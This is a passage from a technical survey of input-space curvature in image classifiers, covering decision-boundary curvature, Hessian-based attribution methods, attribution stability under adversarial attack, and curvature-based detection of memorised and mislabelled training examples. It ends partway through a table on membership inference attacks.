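The shape operator combines these rates for all directions along the surface into one matrix. If n is ∇F divided by its length, the matrix is P Hess(F) P / ‖∇F‖, where P = I − nnᵀ removes the part of a vector perpendicular to the surface. The principal curvatures are the eigenvalues of this matrix restricted to the d − 1 directions along the surface. A sphere of radius 2 has a principal curvature of 1/2 in every direction. The sign depends on the order in which we subtract the logits and on a convention that differs between papers.

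Multiplying both logits by a constant scales Hess(F) and ∇F by the same factor, so the boundary's curvature doesn't change. The softmax has no effect either, because two classes have equal probabilities exactly when their logits are equal.

For two classes and smooth logits, the Hessian of the loss does contain the boundary's curvature, but its largest eigenvalue can hide it. Take a classifier with two input features and margin M = 4 − ‖x‖², which assigns a disc of radius 2 to the true class. The table gives the second derivatives of the loss at the boundary point (2, 0):

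| Logits multiplied by | Across the boundary | Along the boundary | Gradient length | Along the boundary, divided by gradient length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 105 | 5 | 10 | 0.5 |

The last column equals the curvature of the disc because, in the full two-class Hessian (1 − p)[p aaᵀ − Hess(M)], the term p aaᵀ is zero in directions along the boundary, and the factor 1 − p cancels when we divide by the gradient length. The largest eigenvalue belongs to the direction across the boundary, where the softmax contributes most of the curvature.

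Inside a linear region of a ReLU network, Hess(M) is zero, so the loss Hessian is just p aaᵀ. All the pointwise curvature of a two-class loss is then perpendicular to the decision boundary, and none of it comes from the boundary's shape. In the two-class example, the loss curvature reaches its maximum of 6.25 on a flat boundary.

A ReLU network's decision boundary consists of flat pieces that meet at the borders between linear regions. Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues (2019), in *The Geometry of Deep Networks*, describe its curvature by the angle θ between neighbouring pieces. If F has gradient α in one region and α′ in the next,

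cos θ = |α·α′| / (‖α‖ ‖α′‖)

If ∇F changes from (3, 4) to (5, 4) at a border, the decision boundary bends there by about 14.5 degrees. Multiplying all the logits by 5 changes the gradients to (15, 20) and (25, 20) but leaves the angle the same. So, as Balestriero and colleagues note, the gradient's length alone can't describe how irregular the boundary is.

They also show that, under simplifying assumptions, the boundary bends more where few units are on. Suppose a network has one hidden layer whose weight vectors are at right angles to each other, and each unit that is on adds a vector of the same length to ∇F. If one unit is on and another switches on, the boundary bends by 45 degrees, but if 100 are already on, switching on one more bends it by only 5.7 degrees. Deep networks don't generally satisfy these assumptions, but the example shows how a surface made of many flat pieces can look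 smoothly curved from a distance.

### Measurements near real images

In *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017), Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the curvature of the decision boundary for two convolutional networks, LeNet and NiN, on CIFAR-10. For each of 1,000 validation images, they searched for the nearest point on the boundary and computed the principal curvatures there. Most were close to zero, so the boundary was nearly flat in most directions. It curved noticeably in a few directions, more often negatively than positively.

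Many of these curved directions were similar across images. Fawzi and colleagues found 200 shared directions from 100 training images, then measured how much of various image changes lay within them by dividing the length of the part within the shared directions by the total length. For LeNet, this ratio was 0.64 for adversarial changes, 0.25 for random noise and 0.10 for the difference between two images. Noise confined to the shared directions also caused far more errors than noise perpendicular to them.

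These results connect boundary curvature with vulnerability, but they don't establish that curvature causes it. A network that responds mainly to a few patterns in its input would have both steep logits and a curved boundary in the directions of those patterns. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) gives curvature a more specific role in explaining universal perturbations, which are single changes that alter the predictions for many different images. It finds that a model with flat boundaries can't fully explain how small such a change can be, and that including curvature explains it better.

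Fawzi and colleagues also used the sign of the average curvature to detect adversarial examples. A minimal adversarial change moves an image just across the boundary, where the two classes exchange roles and the curvature of the same piece of boundary has the opposite sign. For the two CIFAR-10 networks, this method correctly identified between 93% and 97% of original and altered images, although the paper's text and results table are inconsistent about which sign indicates an altered image. Detection became less accurate when the adversarial changes were two or five times as long, as we would expect, because the method relies on the boundary being very close.

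The measurements are hard to explain for ReLU networks, where Hess(F) is zero away from borders and every principal curvature should therefore be zero too. Fawzi and colleagues don't explain how they obtained second derivatives for ReLU units. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, report that the same research group used finite differences to avoid this problem. If the 2017 measurements were also made with finite differences, they describe curvature at a finite scale and depend on the step size.

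Paiton and colleagues avoided the problem by replacing the ReLUs with ELUs and training the networks from scratch. The slope of an ELU is continuous at zero, so none of the curvature is concentrated on borders. The replacement had little effect on accuracy, but they measured the boundaries of smooth networks. They did not test whether the boundaries of ReLU networks have similar curvature at a comparable scale.

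One study compared two ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. For each test image, it searched for the shortest change that altered the prediction, then for the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on. The curvature measurements used 50 images and ten such directions per image.

Every boundary point they examined had both positive and negative principal curvatures, so the boundary was saddle-shaped there, bending towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. The average curvature at these points tended to be negative for the ordinary network. Curvature was stronger along adversarial directions than along random ones, which agrees with Fawzi and colleagues' finding that the vulnerable directions are also curved.

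Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, both near adversarial examples and between pairs of test images. Boundary curvature doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, so lower confidence or uniformly smaller logit gradients can't explain this. The flattening is therefore better evidence that the boundary changed shape than a drop in the loss Hessian's eigenvalues would be. A much larger network, a WideResNet-70, gave similar results on ten images.

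Paiton and colleagues also tested formulas from earlier papers on spheres, whose principal curvatures all equal one divided by the radius. They report errors in a 2016 formula by Poole and colleagues and in a version from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis, and describe their own method as the correct one. The two errors differ in importance:

- The 2016 formula gives d eigenvalues, although the boundary has only d − 1 principal curvatures. Its average error for a five-dimensional sphere of radius 1 was 0.2, which is exactly what four correct values and one extra zero would produce. The same holds for the other spheres in the test. For an image with 3,072 features, one extra zero would hardly matter.
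- The 2019 formula uses I − ∇F∇Fᵀ in place of P, without dividing the gradient by its length. This removes the perpendicular direction only if ∇F happens to have length one. Otherwise the result can mix the boundary's curvature with the curvature of F across it, and its errors in the test were often orders of magnitude larger than the true values.

Fawzi and colleagues print the same unnormalised matrix, but their formula for the curvature in a single direction along the boundary is correct and matches the derivation by Paiton and colleagues. Code that normalised the gradient would have produced correct values despite the misprint. Paiton and colleagues accept that the earlier calculations may have been right for the cases considered.

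Even a correct measurement of boundary curvature doesn't give the distance to the boundary. A flat boundary can be 0.01 or 10 away from an image. Curvature determines how this distance changes with direction. Over a small sideways distance t, a boundary with curvature κ departs from a flat one by about ½κt². With κ = 0.5 and t = 0.2, the departure is only 0.01.

In Paiton and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training made the decision boundary flatter and also moved it farther from the images. Changes of length 0.25 or less, along the direction with the nearest boundary found, left the ordinary network with 1.9% accuracy and the adversarially trained one with 79.9%. Around every tested image, the search found ten perpendicular directions in which a change of length 0.5 or less altered the ordinary network's prediction. Comparing these two networks can't establish how much of the gain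 in robustness came from the flatter boundary and how much from its greater distance.

Sun (2026), in *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack*, compared the curvature of decision boundaries across a wide range of classifiers. The method estimates curvature from a network's outputs for chosen inputs, without access to its gradients, so it doesn't require second derivatives and can be applied to ReLU networks. Sun found a statistical connection between boundary curvature and robustness, but this correlation doesn't establish that making the boundary flatter would move it further from the images.

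## What does the Hessian add to an explanation of a single prediction?

Most attributions start from the gradient of the output or the loss. The Hessian could improve them by accounting for the loss's curvature and for interactions between features. It can also indicate how much a gradient-based attribution will change when the input changes slightly. Inside a linear region, though, adding the Hessian often changes the attribution scores little, and with two classes it doesn't change them at all.

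### Adding curvature to the scores

Singla and colleagues define the importance of features through a hypothetical change Δ to the input. They look for the Δ that raises the loss most, with limits on its length and on the number of features it alters, and use the size of each entry as that feature's score. To make this practical, they approximate the loss and turn the limits into penalties:

gᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ − λ‖Δ‖² − λ₁ Σ_i |Δ_i|

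Here g is the gradient of the loss, H is the input Hessian, λ penalises the length of Δ, and λ₁ pushes small entries to exactly zero. The Δ that maximises this expression is the context-aware second-order interpretation, or CASO. The first-order version, CAFO, leaves out the Hessian term.

Without the sparsity term, both have closed forms. Setting the derivative with respect to Δ to zero gives g + HΔ − 2λΔ = 0, so

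CAFO: Δ = g / (2λ)

CASO: Δ = (2λI − H)⁻¹ g

The largest eigenvalue of H must be less than 2λ to guarantee that a maximum exists, because otherwise the curvature term can outgrow the penalty. Singla and colleagues set λ to 10 more than half the largest eigenvalue.

CAFO divides the whole gradient by 2λ, while CASO divides the gradient's component along each Hessian eigenvector by 2λ − μ, where μ is that eigenvector's eigenvalue. CASO therefore emphasises directions in which the loss curves strongly. Suppose the gradient has equal components along two eigenvectors with eigenvalues 20 and 2, and λ is 20, the largest eigenvalue. CASO divides the components by 20 and 38, so the first becomes 1.9 times as large as the second.

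With two classes this can't happen. The Hessian is p(1 − p)aaᵀ, where a is the difference between the two logit gradients, and g is a multiple of a. The gradient is therefore an eigenvector of H, and CASO only rescales it:

Δ = g / (2λ − μ), with μ = p(1 − p)‖a‖²

In the earlier example with a = (3, 4) and margin 2, the gradient of the loss is (−0.36, −0.48) and μ is 2.62. With 2λ = 22.62, CAFO gives (−0.016, −0.021) and CASO gives (−0.018, −0.024), both in the ratio 3 to 4. Visualisation software rescales the scores for display, so the two maps look identical at every level of confidence. Even with the sparsity term, HΔ is still a multiple of g, so CASO gives the same map that CAFO would give with a smaller λ₁.

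Singla and colleagues introduced the sparsity term to capture groups of features that work together, but only the Hessian can make one feature's score depend on another's. CAFO has no Hessian term, so its exact solution treats each feature separately. It sets gradient entries smaller than λ₁ in magnitude to zero, moves the rest towards zero by λ₁ and divides them by 2λ. It therefore keeps the same features as a cut-off on the gradient would.

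### The test on ImageNet

To isolate the effect of the Hessian, Singla and colleagues set λ₁ to zero and computed both maps for 1,000 random ImageNet validation images with a ResNet-50. They rescaled the two maps to the same length and measured the distance between them. The maps were nearly the same when the network was confident and differed substantially when it wasn't. An SE-ResNet-50, which contains sigmoids and so isn't piecewise linear, showed a similar pattern.

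Singla and colleagues attribute the agreement between the CASO and gradient maps at high confidence to their rank-one theorem, in which the leading eigenvector becomes parallel to the gradient. Their choice of λ offers a simpler explanation. If L is the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, then 2λ = L + 20, and CASO divides the gradient's components along the eigenvectors by numbers between 20 and L + 20. When L is much smaller than 20, these numbers are almost equal, so the two maps point in nearly the same direction whatever the eigenvectors are. The sine of the angle between them is at most L/(L + 40), so the angle is at most about 1 degree for L = 1, 19 degrees for L = 20 and 56 degrees for L = 200.

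High confidence shrinks L through saturation, so the maps would agree even if H had many equal eigenvalues. Plotting the distance between the maps against confidence therefore can't show whether they agree because of saturation or because of H's eigenvalues. The test may also understate the Hessian's effect, because Singla and colleagues computed the maps with ten steps of gradient ascent from zero, and the first step is parallel to the gradient g.

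This experiment doesn't show that the second-order map is more faithful to the network at low confidence. Singla and colleagues call that a conjecture, and the experiment measured only how far apart the maps were. They compared their maps with those of other methods by eye, checking whether each map highlighted the object instead of the background and, when an image contained two objects, whether it highlighted the predicted one. A map could pass both checks even if the network had relied on the background.

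A direct test would move each image by the same small distance along each map and compare the increases in the loss. The attacks by Torop and colleagues are close to this test, and adding the pointwise Hessian to the gradient barely strengthened them. But those results don't separate low-confidence images from the rest, and the Hessian should help most on low-confidence images.

### Interactions between pairs of features

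Two features interact if the effect of one depends on the value of the other. The off-diagonal entries of a Hessian measure this directly, but only very near the input. Janizek and colleagues illustrate this limitation with a network that computes "exclusive or" (XOR), whose output is high when exactly one of two binary features is on. The output is flat around all four possible inputs, so the Hessian there is zero even though the features interact strongly.

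Their method, Integrated Hessians, extends an attribution method called Integrated Gradients. That method accumulates a feature's slope along the straight line from a baseline x′, such as an all-black image, to the input x:

φ_i = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Here f is the output to be explained, and the scores of all features add up to f(x) − f(x′). Each score φ_i is itself a function of the input, so we can apply the same method to it and find how much feature j contributed to it. For two different features, this gives

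Γ_ij = (x_i − x′_i)(x_j − x′_j) ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ ∂²f(x′ + αβ(x − x′))/∂x_i∂x_j dα dβ

The second derivative depends only on the product t = αβ, so the double integral reduces to a single integral over t with weight −t log t. This weight peaks 37% of the way from the baseline to the input and is zero at both ends, so the Hessian at the input itself has no influence on the result.

Janizek and colleagues prove that the interactions satisfy several axioms, including these:

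- Completeness: the values Γ_ij for all pairs, including each feature with itself, add up to f(x) − f(x′).
- Self-completeness: Γ_ii is the feature's score φ_i minus its interactions with all other features. If it has no interactions, Γ_ii equals φ_i.
- Symmetry: Γ_ij equals Γ_ji.

The function f = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ reproduces XOR for inputs of 0 and 1. With the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives both features a score of zero at (1, 1), as it does at (0, 0). Integrated Hessians gives each feature a main effect Γ_ii of 0.5 at (1, 1) and sets both interactions, Γ₁₂ and Γ₂₁, to −0.5. These four values sum to zero, but they show that each feature would have raised the output on its own.

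The division between main effects and interactions is partly a convention. For the pure product x₁x₂ at (1, 1), all four entries are 0.25, so half of the output counts as main effects even though neither feature has an effect on its own.

For a logit of a ReLU network, automatic differentiation gives zero for every interaction because it omits the spikes in the second derivative at the borders between linear regions. Take f = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 at (1, 1) and 0 if either feature is off. The exact value of the interaction Γ₁₂, including the spike, is 0.17, but automatic differentiation gives 0. The four computed entries then add up to 0.31 instead of 1, which violates completeness. Replacing the ReLU with SoftPlus, as Janizek and colleagues do, restores the value of 0.17 for β = 10.

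Janizek and colleagues tested the method on simulated data where the interactions were known. Each example had ten independent, normally distributed features, and its label was a weighted sum of 20 of the 45 possible pairwise interactions. In one version, each interaction was the hyperbolic tangent of the sum of two features. Other versions used products, cosines, maxima and minima. A three-layer network learned to predict the labels with a correlation above 0.99. They then removed interactions from the data in order of estimated importance, retrained the network and measured how fast its error rose, with a faster rise indicating a better ranking.

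Integrated Hessians produced a faster rise than the pointwise Hessian and two methods designed for neural networks. The comparison with the fourth competitor, the Shapley interaction index, is less clear. Janizek and colleagues write that Integrated Hessians outperformed every competitor on all five types of interaction, but in the caption for the hyperbolic tangent results they make an exception for an approximate version of this index, which comes from game theory and considers all subsets of features. The approximate version scales poorly. They estimated that computing all pairwise interactions for 1,000 inputs with 500 features would take 1,000 hours.

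They also applied the method to the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a transformer, rated it positive with 98.2% confidence, and a convolutional network rated it negative with 97.6% confidence. The transformer had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad", while the convolutional network had mostly negative interactions, such as between "movie" and "bad". These interactions help explain why only the transformer got the sentence right.

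### Explaining a logit or a probability

The choice of output can change the sign of an interaction. With two classes, let M again be the logit of class 1 minus the logit of class 2, and let p be the probability of class 1. Inside a linear region, the second derivatives of M are zero, those of p change sign at p = 0.5, and those of log p keep the same sign.

Suppose M = b + 3x₁ + 3x₂, so the features add up before the softmax. The table gives the interaction Γ₁₂ for input (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0).

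| Constant b | Change in p | Γ₁₂ for M | Γ₁₂ for p | Γ₁₂ for log p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 to 0.88 | 0 | 0.09 | −0.33 |
| 0 | 0.50 to 0.998 | 0 | −0.12 | −0.20 |

With b = −4, either feature alone raises the probability only to 0.27, but together they raise it to 0.88, so they seem to reinforce each other. With b = 0, either feature alone raises it to 0.95, which leaves little for the other to add, so they seem redundant. The network combines the features the same way in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the softmax.

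Inside a linear region, the Hessian of the log-probability is the same for every class. So if the path from the baseline stays in one region, a pair of features will have the same interaction in the explanation of "cat" as in the explanation of "dog".

The probability is the right output to use for finding out how two features jointly affected the reported confidence. The logits, with the ReLUs smoothed, are better for finding out whether the network itself combines the features. But a single logit can also mislead, because adding the same function of the input to every logit changes all the logit gradients but none of the probabilities. Srinivas and colleagues cite earlier work on this weakness as their reason for studying gradients of the loss. The difference between two logits avoids this weakness because the added function cancels, and it still leaves out the softmax.

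### How curvature limits changes in an attribution

Wang and colleagues study attacks that change the attribution but not the predicted class. These attacks come from two papers published in 2019. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou introduced attacks that target the highest-scoring features, move the attribution map's centre of mass or steer the map towards a chosen pattern. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski and colleagues improved the steering attack by also keeping the network's outputs close to their original values. According to Wang and colleagues, Dombrowski's group also proved that gradient maps are more stable in SoftPlus networks than in ReLU networks.

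A step of length r changes the gradient by at most r times the largest absolute eigenvalue that the Hessian has anywhere along the step. Wang and colleagues use the eigenvalue at the starting point, which gives an estimate but not a guarantee.

Srinivas and colleagues limit the change relative to the gradient's original length. Let C be the largest normalised curvature within reach of the step. Along the path, the gradient then changes at a rate of at most C times its current length, so it can grow no faster than exponentially:

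‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ / ‖g(x)‖ ≤ exp(rC) − 1 ≤ rC exp(rC)

They prove the looser limit on the right, and for very small steps both limits are close to rC. As an illustration, we can replace the maximum with the average values from their CIFAR-100 comparison. For a step of 0.01, the standard network's C of 271 allows the gradient to change by 14 times its own length, which is too much for the limit to be useful. The network that combines the low-curvature design with a gradient penalty has a C of 25, which allows a change of only 29%.

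Srinivas and colleagues also measured how much gradients changed when they added random noise of length 0.001 to 0.1 to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images. The changes were about ten times smaller in the low-curvature networks than in the standard one and closely followed the predicted trend. Random noise is a much milder test than an attack designed to change the gradients.

These limits cover changes in both the length and direction of the gradient, but rescaling a map for display removes the length. In the two-class example, a step of 0.1 from margin 2 towards the decision boundary makes the gradient of the loss 53% longer without turning it. In a two-class ReLU network, the direction can change only at a border between linear regions, where the pointwise Hessian doesn't exist. With more classes the Hessian can turn the gradient, but if one eigenvector dominates and is nearly parallel to the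 gradient, most of the curvature still affects only the length. The map can therefore be stable even when an eigenvalue is large, or unstable despite a small eigenvalue if there is a border nearby.

### Training for stable attributions

Wang and colleagues penalise the Hessian's largest eigenvalue during training, a method they call smooth surface regularisation. They tested it on a 20-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10. They attacked the gradient maps of 500 images for 50 steps, changing each colour value by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 brightness levels. For each metric, they report the area under its curve over the four attack sizes, on a logarithmic scale. The averages in the table are that area divided by the width of the scale. A rank correlation of 1 means the attack left the order of the features unchanged, and a cosine distance of 0 means the map kept its direction.

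| Training | Rank correlation, top-feature attack | Cosine distance, top-feature attack | Rank correlation, targeted attack | Cosine distance, targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Eigenvalue penalty | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| Adversarial training | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients penalty | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

The eigenvalue penalty made the maps clearly more stable than normal training did. Since both metrics ignore the gradient's length, the penalty must have done more than keep that length steady, perhaps by changing the logit gradients. The last method, which penalises changes in Integrated Gradients directly, gave the most stable maps, but its network classified only 49.5% of the training images correctly, compared with 81.2% for the eigenvalue penalty. Tripling the strength of the eigenvalue penalty lowered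 training accuracy to 62% without reliably improving stability.

The comparison with adversarial training is unfair because Wang and colleagues trained that network on adversarial changes with an ℓ2 length of 0.25 while pixel values ran from 0 to 255. A change of that size is equivalent to shifting one colour value in the image by a quarter of a brightness level. They note that adversarial training protected attributions much better when they used pixel values from 0 to 1. On ImageNet, they tested ResNet-50 networks that others had trained. Under the top-feature attack, the average cosine distance for gradient maps was 0.31 with normal training and 0.10 with adversarial training on changes of up to 8 brightness levels.

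Smoothing the attribution requires no retraining. For the normally trained ResNet-50, SmoothGrad reduced the distance from 0.31 to 0.16. Wang and colleagues prove that if the explained output never exceeds F in absolute value, two SmoothGrad maps can differ by at most 2F/σ² times the distance between the inputs, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Doubling σ therefore cuts this limit to a quarter. On 200 ImageNet images, attacks designed to move the centre of mass of the plain gradient map changed Integrated Gradients by an average distance of 0.26, but SmoothGrad by only 0.16.

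*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) raises the learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the weights, instead of adding a penalty. Large updates overshoot where the loss curves sharply in the weights, so training can settle only where that curvature is low. For a squared loss near the end of training, earlier work shows that the total weight curvature is at most about 2 divided by the learning rate. Another theorem limits how steeply the logits can change with the input, given how steeply they change with the weights. When the logits change less steeply with the input, the input curvature is lower.

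This argument motivates the method but doesn't prove that it works. Both steps give upper bounds, and a smaller upper bound on the curvature doesn't imply smaller curvature. To get from one to the other, the proof assumes that the difference between each bound and the true value shrinks as the learning rate rises. But this works against the conclusion, because it puts the true curvature closer to its upper bound at the higher learning rate. The proof also drops the curvature of the logits because the predicted class has a probability near 1, although the softmax term shrinks just as fast as that probability approaches 1.

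The experiments provide better evidence. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer from scratch on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and stopped training once the loss fell to a set threshold. They used the gradient of the predicted class's log-probability as the map and searched for the small input change that altered it most. Their sensitivity measure is the distance between the original and altered maps after rescaling both to length one. It is 0 if the direction stays the same and 2 if it reverses. Each entry gives validation accuracy, then sensitivity:

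| Method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning rate | 77%, 0.61 | 67%, 0.11 |
| High learning rate | 83%, 0.10 | 73%, 0.07 |
| Gradient penalty | 84%, 0.11 | 74%, 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78%, 0.21 | 68%, 0.08 |
| Search for flat minima | 79%, 0.30 | 66%, 0.10 |
| SoftPlus before training | 75%, 0.10 | 63%, 0.07 |
| SoftPlus after training | 10%, 0.00 | 59%, 0.06 |

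For the ResNet-50, the higher learning rate reduced the average change in the map, measured as an angle, from about 36 to 6 degrees and also improved accuracy. Training with the gradient penalty worked about as well but took roughly four times as long. In the vision transformer, a high rate for all the weights made training unstable, so Mehrpanah and colleagues used a rate ten times lower for the final layer. The transformer's maps were already fairly stable, which left less room for improvement.

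Part of the advantage over the alternatives could come from the experimental design. Mehrpanah and colleagues chose the ordinary rate low enough for every method to train, and tuned the alternatives at that rate. Some alternatives might also have benefited from a higher rate. The attack has a weakness in ReLU networks, because the second derivatives it follows there come only from the softmax and contain no information about nearby borders. A stronger attack might find larger changes, especially in these networks.

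Input curvature doesn't govern every kind of attribution. Some explanations of transformers use attention weights, which show how strongly the network combines different parts of the input. With standard softmax attention, higher learning rates concentrated these weights on fewer parts and made them easier to alter. When Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced the softmax with attention whose weights needn't sum to one, a higher learning rate could make the attention maps more stable, but the effect depended heavily on the activation function.

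### Stable attributions can be wrong

A method that produces the same map for every image is perfectly stable but does not explain any of the predictions. Stability can also come from damaging the classifier. In experiments by Mehrpanah and colleagues, the most stable ResNet-50 was the one whose ReLUs they replaced after training. Its sensitivity was 0.00, but its accuracy was 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. Its gradient may describe the altered network correctly, but that network no longer behaves like the one a user wanted to explain.

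Sometimes a correct attribution has to change abruptly. In the one-input network from the first section, the logit of class A has slope 2 just below x = 1 and −1 just above it, so an accurate gradient map changes sign there. SmoothGrad would give a value between 2 and −1 on both sides, which is a reasonable average for the neighbourhood but not the network's slope at either point. Training methods avoid this problem because they change the classifier itself, which can make its exact gradient more stable.

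Even an exact and stable gradient can miss the features that matter. The XOR network is flat around (1, 1), so its gradient stays close to zero under small changes to the input, yet switching off either feature would change the output. Checking an attribution therefore requires changing the features it ranks highest and measuring the effect. Janizek and colleagues did this for interactions by removing them and retraining the network. The stability scores of Wang and colleagues and of Mehrpanah and colleagues only compare attribution maps with each other, so a map that is wrong in the same way before and after an attack gets a perfect score.

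## Can input curvature pick out memorised or unusual examples?

Input curvature can pick out many memorised and mislabelled training images, but low confidence or high loss often identifies the same ones. These signals overlap because the trace of the input Hessian depends on the softmax probabilities, which a single forward pass provides. Curvature has usually done better in direct comparisons, though sometimes by only a point or two. Some proposed uses of curvature have not been compared this way.

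### What input loss curvature measures

Input loss curvature is the trace of the input Hessian of the loss. For a two-class ReLU network it equals p(1 − p)‖a‖², where p is the predicted probability of one class and a is the difference between the two logit gradients. The factor p(1 − p) depends only on confidence, so curvature adds information beyond confidence only through ‖a‖², which measures how steeply the difference between the logits changes with the input.

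Suppose a trained network gives the correct label a probability p of 0.999 for a typical image and 0.95 for a memorised one. The loss is then 51 times as large for the memorised image, and p(1 − p) is 48 times as large. If the logits are also twice as steep around the memorised image, the curvature is 190 times as large. Steeper logits are plausible because the prediction has to change between that image and nearby images with a different label.

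Changing an example's label changes the loss but not the curvature, as long as the network stays the same. If the network gives an image a 99% probability of being a cat and a 1% probability of being a dog, changing the label from "cat" to "dog" raises the loss from 0.01 to 4.6. A wrong label therefore affects curvature mainly by changing what the network learns during training.

In practice, Garg and colleagues estimate a slightly different quantity. They add a random vector hv to the image, where each entry of v is +1 or −1, and measure how much the gradient g of the loss changes:

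score = average of ‖g(x + hv) − g(x)‖²

The score uses ten random vectors and a step size of h = 0.001, which changes each colour value by about a quarter of a brightness level if pixels run from 0 to 1. If the step crosses no border between linear regions, the score is approximately h² times the sum of the squared eigenvalues of H. With two classes, this ranks images in the same order as the trace, because H has only one non-zero eigenvalue. With more classes, the order can change. For example, eigenvalues of 3 and 0 have a smaller sum than 2 and 2 but a larger sum of squares.

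### Memorised and mislabelled training images

A common measure of memorisation, due to Vitaly Feldman, is the probability that a network predicts an example's label when trained with that example, minus the probability when trained without it. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang trained thousands of networks to estimate these memorisation scores for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Garg and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 per dataset and averaged the curvature score over training. The cosine similarity between the averaged curvature scores and the memorisation scores was 0.82 for CIFAR-100 and 0.72 for ImageNet.

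These cosine similarities are weaker evidence of a relationship than correlations of the same size would be. Cosine similarity doesn't subtract each list's average, so two unrelated lists of mostly positive numbers can have a high similarity. Two lists of independent numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a similarity of about 0.75, and two from an exponential distribution, which is more skewed, have a similarity of 0.5. The similarity was higher among the most memorised images, at 0.90 and 0.87, but those images also have memorisation scores that are closer to each other, which by itself raises cosine similarity.

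A clearer test used images that Garg and colleagues had mislabelled on purpose. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled image scores higher than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one. Random scoring would give 50%. Confident Learning is an existing method that estimates label errors from the predictions of networks trained on other parts of the data.

| Dataset | Share mislabelled | Low confidence | Confident Learning | Curvature |
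|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1% | 99.4% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| MNIST | 10% | 96.1% | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 84.2% | 92.4% | 97.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 81.5% | 93.4% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 85.0% | 83.1% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 83.4% | 84.6% | 84.3% |

Curvature beat low confidence in every row, with the largest leads on CIFAR-10. Garg and colleagues say in the abstract of their 2024 conference paper that curvature outperforms existing approaches to finding mislabelled examples. The 2023 figures support this except at 10% on the two CIFAR datasets, where Confident Learning was slightly ahead.

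Averaging over training may matter as much as the choice of score. On CIFAR-100, the average curvature of the training images rose until the network began to overfit, then fell because of saturation, while the curvature of validation images kept rising. Late in training, the curvature from a single epoch matched the memorisation scores less well. Confidence measured only at the end would have a similar weakness, because by then the network fits even the wrong labels. In later work, each example's total loss over training identified duplicate images more reliably than curvature did.

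Garg and colleagues also found that when they trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, 36 of the 60 highest-curvature images in CIFAR-100 belonged to duplicated pairs with conflicting labels. In ImageNet, 45 of the top 100 did. High loss should reveal such pairs too, because a network must give identical images identical probabilities. Its average loss on the pair therefore can't fall below log 2, or 0.69, while its loss on most other training images approaches zero.

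Someone may also corrupt training data deliberately by planting a trigger. Granziol found that the top eigenvector of the input Hessian can reveal the trigger, but doesn't always.

### A theory connecting curvature, memorisation and privacy

Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links*, prove an upper bound on the memorisation score of an example:

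memorisation ≤ curvature / L + c₁

Curvature is the trace of H at the example, averaged over networks trained without that example. L is the largest possible loss, and the constant c₁ is the same for every example. The theorem assumes that removing one example barely changes the average loss, that training loss is close to test loss, and that the model's bias is limited. It also assumes that the dataset contains another example near this one and that the Hessian changes gradually with the input.

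ReLU networks violate the last assumption, because their gradient can jump at the borders between linear regions. The constant is also a problem, because one of its terms is (4m − 1)γ/L, where m is the number of training examples and γ reflects the gap between training and test loss. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100, this term alone exceeds 1 unless γ is below about five millionths of L. Memorisation scores can't exceed 1, so a bound above 1 is uninformative.

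To test the theorem, Ravikumar and colleagues used 1,000 networks trained on CIFAR-100 and 100 trained on ImageNet. They sorted the images into 50 bins by memorisation score, plotted the highest curvature in each bin and found a roughly linear trend. Under the theorem, a highly memorised image must have high curvature, so one with low curvature would be a counterexample, but plotting only the highest curvature in each bin hides such images. Their curvature estimate is also based on squared eigenvalues, so doubling H quadruples it, and a linear trend in the estimate isn't the linear relation in the theorem.

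They also connect curvature with differential privacy, a guarantee that adding or removing one example changes the probability of any training outcome by at most a factor of exp(ε). A smaller ε means stronger privacy. They prove that under this guarantee the memorisation score is at most 1 − exp(−ε), which is 0.63 for ε = 1. Their upper bound on average curvature includes the term 1 − exp(−ε) multiplied by L(m + 1).

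Their measurements of curvature in private networks don't test the factor 1 − exp(−ε), because it rises only from 0.993 to 1 over the values of ε they used, 5 to 100. The close fit they report must therefore come almost entirely from L, which they allowed to vary with ε along a fitted curve. The results show how average curvature varied with ε, but they provide little evidence about whether the theorem explains that variation.

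### Telling training images from test images

Test images have higher curvature than training images on average, as Yao and colleagues also found. *Curvature Clues*, by Ravikumar, Soufleri and Roy, uses this difference in a membership inference attack, which tries to determine whether an example was in a network's training set. Researchers use such attacks to measure how much private information a network leaks. This one needs only the network's outputs. It estimates the curvature from the loss at slightly altered copies of an image, then compares the result with curvature scores from dozens of similar networks, some trained with the image and some without.

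The table gives the AUROC for two versions of their attack and four based on confidence or loss:

| Score | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
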